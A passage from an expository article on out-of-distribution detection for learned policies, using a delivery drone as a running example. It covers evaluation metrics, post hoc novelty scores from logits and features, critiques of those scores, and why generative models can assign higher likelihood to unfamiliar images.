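# Out-of-distribution detection for learned policies

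## What does it mean for a policy to meet an input outside its training distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning system runs, that an input does not come from the distribution that produced the system's training data. Learned models tend to do well on data similar to their training data, but their accuracy on other data is unknown until tested. This is a more pressing problem for a policy, a learned rule that maps an agent's observations to actions, than for a photo classifier that mislabels a strange picture, because the agent keeps acting on the policy's output in unfamiliar situations.

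*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery drone as one of its two running examples. That drone has separate modules for perception, prediction and control, but for simplicity, suppose that a single learned policy turns each camera image into a steering command, and that engineers trained it on daytime flights over one city. Everything that shaped those flights (the streets, the weather, the camera, the habits of whoever flew the drone) determines the training distribution. An image is in-distribution if the same process could have produced it, so an image from a night flight is out-of-distribution.

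The boundary of the training distribution is vague. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, took a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test photographs step by step. Accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The data don't determine at which step the photographs left the training distribution. Only the training examples themselves are indisputably in-distribution, so whoever builds an out-of-distribution test has to choose where to draw the line.

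### From a score to an alarm

A detector computes a novelty score *s(x)* for each input *x*, higher when the input looks less like the training data, and raises an alarm when *s(x)* exceeds a threshold *τ*. Some papers score familiarity instead. Engineers usually choose *τ* with a calibration set of normal data kept out of training. For the drone, they might score the images from a few hundred ordinary flights and set *τ* so that 5% of those images score above it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of tests for agents, uses a stricter rule for one of its detectors, setting *τ* to the highest score that any held-out normal step received.

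An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response. A drone can land, or carry on in a degraded mode, perhaps slower and higher. A car can warn the driver and hand over the wheel. The choice is easier for a household robot arm, which can leave an unfamiliar object alone instead of picking it up and dropping it. All of these responses have drawbacks. Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone with impaired sensing might land on a busy road, so engineers have to show that the fallback is safe too. Asking a person for help takes time, which a drone closing on a power line doesn't have. The response therefore helps determine how early the detector has to fire and how many needless alarms the operator can tolerate.

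Each decision has one of four outcomes. On an OOD input, the detector either raises an alarm (a detection) or stays silent (a miss). On an in-distribution input, it either correctly stays silent or raises a false alarm. Raising the threshold *τ* reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the detector grounds the drone less often for odd shadows but is more likely to let it keep flying in the dark.

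To compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It has a plain reading as a probability:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

where one input is a random OOD example, the other a random in-distribution one, and ties count half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a drone flies with one threshold, and a good average over all thresholds is no promise about that one.

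FPR95 is the detector's error rate on one class when the threshold is set so that it gets 95% of the other class right, but papers differ on which class sets the threshold. *In or Out?* (2023), a critique of image benchmarks, sets the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs and defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. Other papers set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that use different versions cite one another without saying which version they use.

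The difference can be large. Suppose the drone's scores on ordinary images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on unfamiliar images follow a wider one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is about 0.81. A threshold of 1.64 accepts 95% of the ordinary images and 43% of the unfamiliar ones, so FPR95 is 43%. If the threshold is instead set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar images, it has to drop to −1.29, which also flags 90% of the ordinary images, so FPR95 is 90%.

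Setting the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs is not sensible for an aircraft, because at ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate averages one false alarm every two seconds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) advises engineers to write the rates of false alarms and missed detections into the requirements before they build anything, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". The rarity of OOD inputs in service also matters, but neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for it.

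### Unfamiliar, unsure and wrong

Three claims about an input are easy to confuse: that it is unlike the training data, that the model has low confidence in its output, and that the output will be wrong. Any of these can be true without the others.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. Given an airplane, which is unlike its training data, it may answer "dog" with high confidence if the airplane has whatever feature separates dogs from cats. Conversely, a blurred photograph of a small furry animal may be quite typical of the training set and still leave the model unsure which label to choose.

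Similar cases arise for the drone. If a pillar is directly ahead, passing left and passing right may be equally good, so the policy splits its preference between them. It is uncertain, but either choice is correct. Snow on the rooftops may be new to the policy but make no difference to the steering. The policy may also fly confidently into a thin cable against a bright sky, even if such a cable appeared on dozens of training flights and nothing in the image is unusual.

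What the operator cares about in the end is the last of the three claims, and Guérin and colleagues give it a formal object. The model scope of a model *f* is the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of all possible inputs and Ω is an oracle that returns the right answer. An ideal monitor would raise an alarm exactly when *x* lies outside the model scope. This scope is specific to one model, so retraining the network with different weights changes it while the training distribution stays the same. An ideal OOD detector depends on the training data, not on the model.

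The training distribution and the model scope can differ in both directions. Some inputs lie outside the training distribution but inside the model scope, because the model generalises. An alarm on one of these reduces availability, for example by making a parcel arrive late. Other inputs are in-distribution, but the model gets them wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set usually contains a few of these. This mismatch is more dangerous, because even a perfect OOD detector would not flag such inputs.

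If an input belongs to a class that a classifier has no label for, every answer the classifier can give is wrong. A policy may still respond correctly to a new kind of object. The drone's outputs are steering commands, for example, and steering around an object may be right even if nothing like it appeared in training. So a new kind of object is weaker evidence of failure for a policy than for a classifier.

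The definition also has to be looser for a policy, since there is seldom exactly one right action. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) let the scope cover all inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate or safe. This requires a standard for what is acceptable. Sinha and colleagues would base that standard on the whole machine's task, and they note that failing to detect a distant bird is less likely to cause a collision than failing to detect a nearby tree.

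Even if model scope is the real target, people still use the training distribution, mostly because nobody has the correct outputs at run time. Engineers can compute the scope afterwards on labelled test data, but at run time they have only the input, the network and what they know about the training data. Guérin and colleagues note that monitors built for either purpose work the same way, by modelling normal data and rejecting inputs that don't match it. They object to how researchers evaluate these monitors, and want every monitor judged by the errors it catches, with unfamiliarity treated only as a proxy.

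Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, allow a detector to reject inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They say that game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) should refuse to act in any environment but the one they trained in. That rule would severely limit a drone that hadn't trained in snow, since it would have to stay on the ground whenever it snowed. The rule makes more sense where a mistake would be very serious and nobody can say in advance which actions would be right, because then the only evidence that the policy is competent comes from its training distribution. How well unfamiliarity predicts failure remains a question for experiments.

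"Out of distribution" gets confused with two related terms, "outside the operational design domain" and "out of model scope". The operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed a system for, regardless of what data they later collected. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the design domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may still be missing from what the model learned. "Out of model scope" has no single settled meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for an input that fails to activate the internal features that the network's output relies on, which is a possible cause of error rather than the error itself.

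### Why an agent differs from an image classifier

Much of the research on OOD detection developed around image classifiers, whose answer to one test image has no effect on the next image. But an agent's actions help generate its later inputs, as Mittag and colleagues stress. Suppose a gust pushes the drone closer to a wall than it came in any training flight. The policy makes a small error on this unfamiliar view and steers closer still, so the next image is even less like the training data. The error and the departure from the training data can increase each other until both are large.

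A policy can also cause distribution shift through its own actions. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that learns a model of how other aircraft and people behave from data collected by a slow, cautious policy. If the drone then relies on that model to fly aggressively, those aircraft and people react in ways the data never covered, and the model becomes dangerously inaccurate. The drone can also limit the shift by avoiding hard manoeuvres where it has little data.

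Successive inputs also resemble one another. Engineers typically shuffle images from many trips and many kinds of weather for training, but any single trip has mostly one kind of weather. If one rainy image crosses the threshold, the next hundred probably will too. The average of one false alarm every two seconds might come from a week with few false alarms followed by a rainy afternoon of constant ones.

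Sometimes the transition dynamics change, meaning the way the next state depends on the current state and the action. If a drone has a worn propeller, for example, each camera image can look ordinary even though the drone no longer moves as commanded. A detector that scores images one at a time is unlikely to detect this change.

Finally, a classifier can decline to answer, but a robot "must always choose an action", as Sinha and colleagues put it, whether or not a detector raises an alarm. Hovering, landing and turning back are all actions, and some may depend on the same camera images that triggered the alarm.

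### Where the idea and the term come from

Concern about unfamiliar inputs predates deep learning. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, said that industry hesitated to use neural networks partly because it was difficult to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. The paper identified novel inputs as an important source of errors and studied how the degree of novelty relates to the reliability of the outputs, using the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines as a test case. Later papers, including *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (2024), credit it with the expectation that a generative model should give unfamiliar inputs a lower likelihood (the probability density it assigns to an input). That expectation turned out to fail for high-dimensional data.

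A year later, in *Neural Networks*, Bishop (1995) described a different safeguard, the reject option, in which the system passes a case to a human expert when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. This addresses uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to. Bishop listed the distribution of the input data as a separate influence on reliability, so he was already distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from uncertain classifications.

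*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the subject by name to AI safety. In one example, a cleaning robot learns on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well, then does damage with them in an office. In another, the robot encounters a pet for the first time, in an office, and tries to wash it with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to often perform well when the distribution changes, and to detect when they are performing badly so that they can act conservatively or ask a person.

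Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, distinguished predicting whether a classifier will err on an example from detecting whether the example comes from a different distribution. They tried the same simple score on both problems, the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. This probability can be very misleading as a measure of confidence. Given random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned its top class an average probability of 91%. Ranking inputs by the score worked much better, separating noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits scored even higher. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

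Yang and colleagues define anomaly detection as finding any departure from a defined normality, and novelty detection as finding examples that belong to no training category. Open-set recognition combines novelty detection with correct classification of the known categories, which makes it nearly the same task as OOD detection for classifiers.

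## How is unfamiliarity read from a trained network's outputs and features?

A trained network already computes most of what a simple novelty score needs. A score is post hoc if it uses a trained network without retraining it. Most post hoc scores were first developed for image classifiers, and not all of them work for policies.

A classifier processes an image *x* in stages. Most of its layers serve to turn the image into a list of numbers *h(x)*, the features, typically several hundred to a few thousand of them. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the features for each class *k*, which gives that class's logit *f_k(x)*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

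$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Very different features can produce the same logits, and very different logits can produce the same probabilities, so information is lost at each stage. Much of the research on post hoc scores involves using an earlier stage to recover useful information that the next one discards.

### Scores from the outputs

The simplest score uses only the probability of the top class:

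$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the maximum softmax probability, reversed here so that a higher score means a less familiar input. With a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, and CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did much worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a network trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 on words from tweets but only 0.61 on words from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The network gave its top label for the weblog words an average probability of 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such confidence to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

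Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to this score and called the result ODIN. They divide the logits by a temperature *T* before applying the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

At the usual setting, *T* = 1, a class whose logit is far below the top one adds almost nothing to the softmax sum. The logits (4, 2, 1) and (4, 2.3, −3) therefore get nearly the same softmax score, with top probabilities of 0.844 and 0.845. At *T* = 10 the top probabilities are 0.39 and 0.43, because the difference between the third logits now has a noticeable effect on the sum. At very high temperatures, the ranking of images depends only on the average gap between the top logit and the others. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses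 that average gap as a score, called LogitGap, on the grounds that unfamiliar images tend to produce flatter logits.

ODIN also alters the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the top probability. ODIN moves every pixel by a tiny amount *ε* in that direction and computes the score on the new image. This tends to raise the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so the score separates the two groups better. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and crops of photographs from another collection as OOD data, ODIN cut FPR95, the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts, from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%. With a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and whole photographs instead of crops, FPR95 fell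 from 82.2% to 44.3%.

Liang and colleagues chose *T* and *ε* separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 held-out images from it. They reported that the choice of tuning images appeared not to matter much. But the drone's engineers can't collect 1,000 images of a situation they haven't foreseen, so this is a lenient test.

Softmax has a further problem when there are many classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes many breeds of dog. A clear picture of an ordinary dog may split its probability among several similar breeds, and its low top probability then makes it look unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skip the softmax and use the largest logit:

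$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$$

This barely raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 0.901 to 0.902, where the ten classes look quite different from one another. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 0.76 to 0.86, but most of that gain came from noise, textures and computer-generated blobs. On real scenes from categories outside the training set, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

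The maximum logit also suits images with several correct labels, such as a street with both a car and a cyclist, because logits, unlike softmax probabilities, don't have to sum to one.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, uses all the logits. With the temperature at 1 it is:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

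Suppose one image has logits (4, 2, 1) and another has (14, 12, 11). The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images get a top probability of 0.844, and changing the temperature can't separate them. Their energies are −4.17 and −14.17, so the energy score ranks the second image as far more familiar. The maximum logit does too, and the two scores usually agree closely because the largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials in the energy score.

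Liu and colleagues derive the exact relation between energy and the softmax score:

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

For both images in the example, the right-hand side is −0.17. Familiar images tend to have a low energy and a high top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference a detector relies on. In the paper's experiments, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

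The energy score's advantage over softmax depends a good deal on the measure used. Averaged over six OOD datasets, energy lowered FPR95 (the share of OOD images accepted) from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and softmax had the better AUROC on two of the six datasets.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy follows the density of the training data, since training lowers the energy of the correct class. This argument is incomplete, because adding the same constant to every logit of an image changes its energy but leaves its probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. The loss therefore does not directly favor low energy for familiar images. Familiar images usually do have low energy, but this is an observed regularity that can fail, because logits can also grow large far from the training data.

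Sun, Guo and Li (2021) traced some of this misplaced confidence to a few features. In an ImageNet classifier, unfamiliar images pushed these features to abnormally high values, which inflated the logits. Their method, ReAct, replaces every feature *h_i* with min(*h_i*, *c*), where *c* is a level that 90% of feature values on familiar images stay below. Computing the energy from the clipped features cut the average FPR95 from 58% to 31%. Classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid that loss by using the original features to classify. Clipping at the level that only 65% of values stay below raised FPR95 to 75%, which is worse than with no clipping.

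### Scores from the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set the logits aside and measure distances between features. They compute the average feature vector *μ_c* of each class in the training data, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around these averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

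$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training data varied along it. Suppose the drone's network had just two uncorrelated features, brightness with a variance of 4 and horizon tilt with a variance of 0.25. Then Σ = diag(4, 0.25). If positions are measured from the training average, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from it, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first image is only one standard deviation brighter than average, while the second is tilted four standard deviations from the average.

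Lee and colleagues justify the formula with a link to the softmax. If the features of each class were Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class, Bayes' rule would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, because the squared terms in *h* are the same for every class and cancel, leaving a weighted sum. They take this as a reason to expect roughly Gaussian features in a softmax classifier, although softmax probabilities don't imply Gaussian features.

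They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as OOD data, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The softmax baseline flagged 32% of the house numbers, the plain Mahalanobis score 55% and ODIN 87%. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN only when the image was altered first, much as ODIN does, which raised its figure to 92%. Also combining scores from several network layers raised it to 96%.

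Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they were not Gaussian. Their own score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales every feature vector to length one, *z* = *h*/‖*h*‖, stores the scaled vectors of all the training images, and measures the distance from a new image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among them:

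$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

For CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour method stored 50,000 vectors and used *k* = 50. On the same network, the average FPR95 (the share of OOD images accepted) was 29% with nearest neighbours and 38% with the Mahalanobis score. The results varied widely between datasets. The Mahalanobis score accepted only 9% of house-number images, against 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of scene images, against 48%.

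Sun, Ming and colleagues improved detection more by changing the features than by changing the distance. Retraining the network with a loss that pulls images of the same class together reduced the average FPR95 for nearest neighbours from 29% to 11%.

The Mahalanobis score can fail badly when there are many classes. In the ReAct experiments on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.55 for it, which is close to chance, compared with 0.86 for the energy score. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first scales the features to length one, as the nearest-neighbour score does. This makes the features of different networks fit the score's assumptions more reliably, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, since updated).

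Features and logits can each miss something that the other contains. A network usually has more features than classes, so there are directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. An image that is strange only in those directions looks normal to every score based on outputs. A purely feature-based measure of strangeness, on the other hand, may ignore which class the image most resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two. They find the subspace that contains most of the variation in the training features and take the part of a new feature vector that sticks out of it, the residual *h*^⊥. Up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking, their score is:

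$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha\,\lVert h^{\perp}(x) \rVert - \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The second term is the energy. The constant *α* scales the residual to match the top logit on average over the training data, so that neither term dominates. With one ImageNet classifier, ViM reached an average AUROC of 0.909 on four OOD datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best of the other scores.

### The newest scores

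Many scores from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how they trim features, normalise them or compare logits, and it is hard to name the strongest. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) cites large benchmarks of medical and industrial images on which the performance of many post hoc scores varied substantially outside the settings they were developed in. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 scores on a deliberately difficult test built from ImageNet validation images whose labels turned out to be wrong. As late as November 2026, the central question of *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) was when a change to the features should be expected to improve the ranking at all.

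The older results suggest why no score is consistently best. The Mahalanobis score is excellent on images of house numbers but poor on scenes, and its ImageNet results depend heavily on the network. A published ranking reflects the network and the unfamiliar images used to produce it, so it is safer to compare a few low-compute scores on the network that will fly the drone.

### What a policy network offers instead

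If the drone chose from a fixed list of manoeuvres, its last layer would produce one logit per manoeuvre, and the softmax would turn these into action probabilities. The formulas above would still apply, but a high softmax score could also mean that several manoeuvres are equally good. For the pillar that the drone can pass on either side, the logits might be (14, 14, 2). The top probability is only 0.5, so the softmax score is high, but the energy is −14.7, as low as for a confident choice. A detector that uses energy or the maximum logit is therefore less likely to flag a free choice as an unfamiliar scene.

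Some agents instead learn action values, which estimate how much future reward will follow each action. The network outputs one value per action, as with logits, but a low action value means that the agent expects little reward. A low maximum value may therefore indicate a bad situation rather than an unfamiliar one. For example, a drone with an almost empty battery should assign low values to every action, even if it trained on hundreds of such flights.

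A policy that outputs a steering angle has no logits. Some output a mean angle and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation can serve as a rough measure of uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, it also controls how much the agent explores, so a large standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean that the observation is unfamiliar. If the network outputs only the angle, engineers need another signal, such as disagreement among several separately trained networks.

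Feature-based scores carry over from classifiers to policies more easily than output-based ones. The layer before the output provides an observation embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the policy has seen. Engineers can store the embeddings of the training observations and compute a nearest-neighbour distance, just as for a classifier. For the Mahalanobis score, they can replace the class averages with a single average for all the data or one for each action. Both scores depend on what the policy has learned to represent, which is what helps it choose actions.

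### Are these scores measuring the right thing?

That dependence underlies the broadest objection to this approach. Li and colleagues argue that training a network only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn what would distinguish unfamiliar inputs, and that a better formula can't supply the missing information. Feature scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, while output scores measure the network's uncertainty among the known labels. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

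Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require noticing how cats differ from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To see how far this applies to larger networks, Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet classifiers. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on the network's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using labels marking each image as familiar or unfamiliar, which no real detector has. On difficult data, such as photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible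 for any score based on those features. That is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores draw curved ones and could in principle do better. In their tests on models of increasing size, though, the best of six common scores always performed worse than the oracle.

Much of the remaining gap came from features irrelevant to the task. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the familiar images from one OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But those directions made detection worse on other OOD datasets, so an engineer would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect in order to choose the right features.

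Lee and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the Mahalanobis score beat plain Euclidean distance, but Li and colleagues found the reverse with an ImageNet classifier. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean one. Detection improved steadily, even though the fit to the training features got worse. The example with brightness and tilt shows how this can happen. Dividing by the variances makes a squared deviation in tilt count 16 times as much as an equal one in brightness, which helps only if unfamiliar scenes are tilted. If they differ mainly in brightness, the rescaling makes them harder to detect.

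Li and colleagues tested output scores from 14 models on three OOD datasets. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, the softmax score also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average, and the averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) were all above 60%. One cause was that many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably divide probability between labels. Output scores separated these ambiguous photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also classified some unfamiliar images confidently, and on pictures of striped textures the output scores did no better than chance.

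Similar figures appeared for language, but they are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they gave it sentence pairs based on image captions, a detector using the model's output scores accepted at least 95% of them as familiar. The pairs come from a different source, but the task and its three possible answers are the same, and the model may well answer many of them correctly.

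Two methods that combine features with logits, ViM and a simple sum of softmax and Mahalanobis scores, did well on textures but were not consistently better elsewhere. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant meant to discount irrelevant features, helped some older networks but did little or nothing for more recent ones. Adding an "anything else" class to the network worked only when the training examples for that class resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. For example, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

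Larger models do better, but the improvement is slow. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was the biggest version of DINOv2, an image model pre-trained on internet-scale data. Even with this model, an oracle had an error of over 5% when separating ImageNet images from images of other classes. The oracle is a linear classifier that has seen labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, and the error is one minus the AUROC, so it ranked more than one in twenty pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order. Real detection scores did worse. Some of the apparent progress from pre-training occurred because the networks had already seen the supposedly unfamiliar images. Among 54 models, detection jumped for those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied those images.

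*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to this critique and mostly supports it. It finds a similar gap between an oracle and real detectors on another set of tests, and also concludes that rescaling by the covariance can harm detection. It adds that a widely used kind of benchmark was faulty because the OOD data included a class on which the network had trained. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The original score was far below 0.5 because the detector had correctly ranked the trained class as familiar. Some of the poor results in this field may therefore come from faulty tests, but this can't explain the result for dogs and cats, where the dogs were new to the network.

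How much the critique matters for a policy depends on which differences the network discards. If the drone should steer around a cat and a dog in the same way, giving them the same embedding does no harm. Problems can arise when a detail that never affected the right action in training does now, such as the pattern on a sign marking a newly closed landing pad. If the embedding doesn't represent that detail, no distance computed from it can reveal the change. Engineers could take features from a large general-purpose image model instead of from the policy itself. Such a model represents many more details, so it would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag many differences that don't affect how the drone should fly.

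## Why do generative models give some unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood?

A detector can avoid the policy's features by using a separate generative model, a network that learns the distribution of its training data. For the drone, this model would learn from the camera images, without steering commands or labels. It has to account for every pixel, including details that the policy's features leave out.

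Many generative models give each image a likelihood *p(x)*, so −log *p(x)* can be used as a novelty score. On some standard test data, however, this score almost always rates unfamiliar images as less novel than familiar ones.

### How a model produces a likelihood

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, goes through an image's colour values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The likelihood of the image is the product of these predictions:

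$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A normalizing flow, such as Glow or RealNVP, is an invertible function *f* that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers *z* = *f(x)*, called its latent representation. Training adjusts *f* so that the latent representations of training images resemble draws from a simple distribution *p_Z*, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood then has two terms:

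$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The second term, the volume term, measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. It is needed because a small neighbourhood receives more probability when *f* stretches it over a larger latent region.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from short codes. Its exact likelihood would require a sum over every code that could have produced the image, so researchers compute a lower bound instead:

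$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *q(z|x)* is the distribution over codes that the encoder produces for an image. The first term is higher when codes drawn from this distribution reproduce the image well, and the second subtracts a penalty when the distribution differs from the one the model assumes for codes in general. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step. One formulation gives a lower bound on the likelihood, like the VAE's, and another treats denoising as a continuous flow, whose likelihood can be approximated numerically.

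There were good reasons to expect a threshold on the likelihood to work. A density has to integrate to one, so a model that raises it on the training images must lower it elsewhere. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) also shows that likelihood is the best possible detector if the unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. The best test compares an input's density under the training distribution with its density under the unfamiliar one, and if the unfamiliar density is constant, only the training density affects the ranking. But the unfamiliar scenes that a drone encounters aren't uniformly distributed, since images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values look like television static.

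### House numbers among animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow models on several image collections and tested them on others. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ *p(x)* divided by the number of colour values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

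| Training data | Test data | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave images of house numbers a much higher likelihood than new photographs of the same kind. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 colour values, which is a density ratio of roughly 2 to the power 3,300. The whole distribution of scores for house numbers was shifted, so a few outliers didn't cause the gap. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. House numbers scored higher throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have helped. PixelCNN and a VAE produced the same reversal, and Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018)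 found the reversal independently in *WAIC, but Why?*.

The problem disappears when the datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured AUROC in both directions in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the OOD data, the likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow and 0.064 for a diffusion model, far worse than chance. With the datasets swapped, the AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.996.

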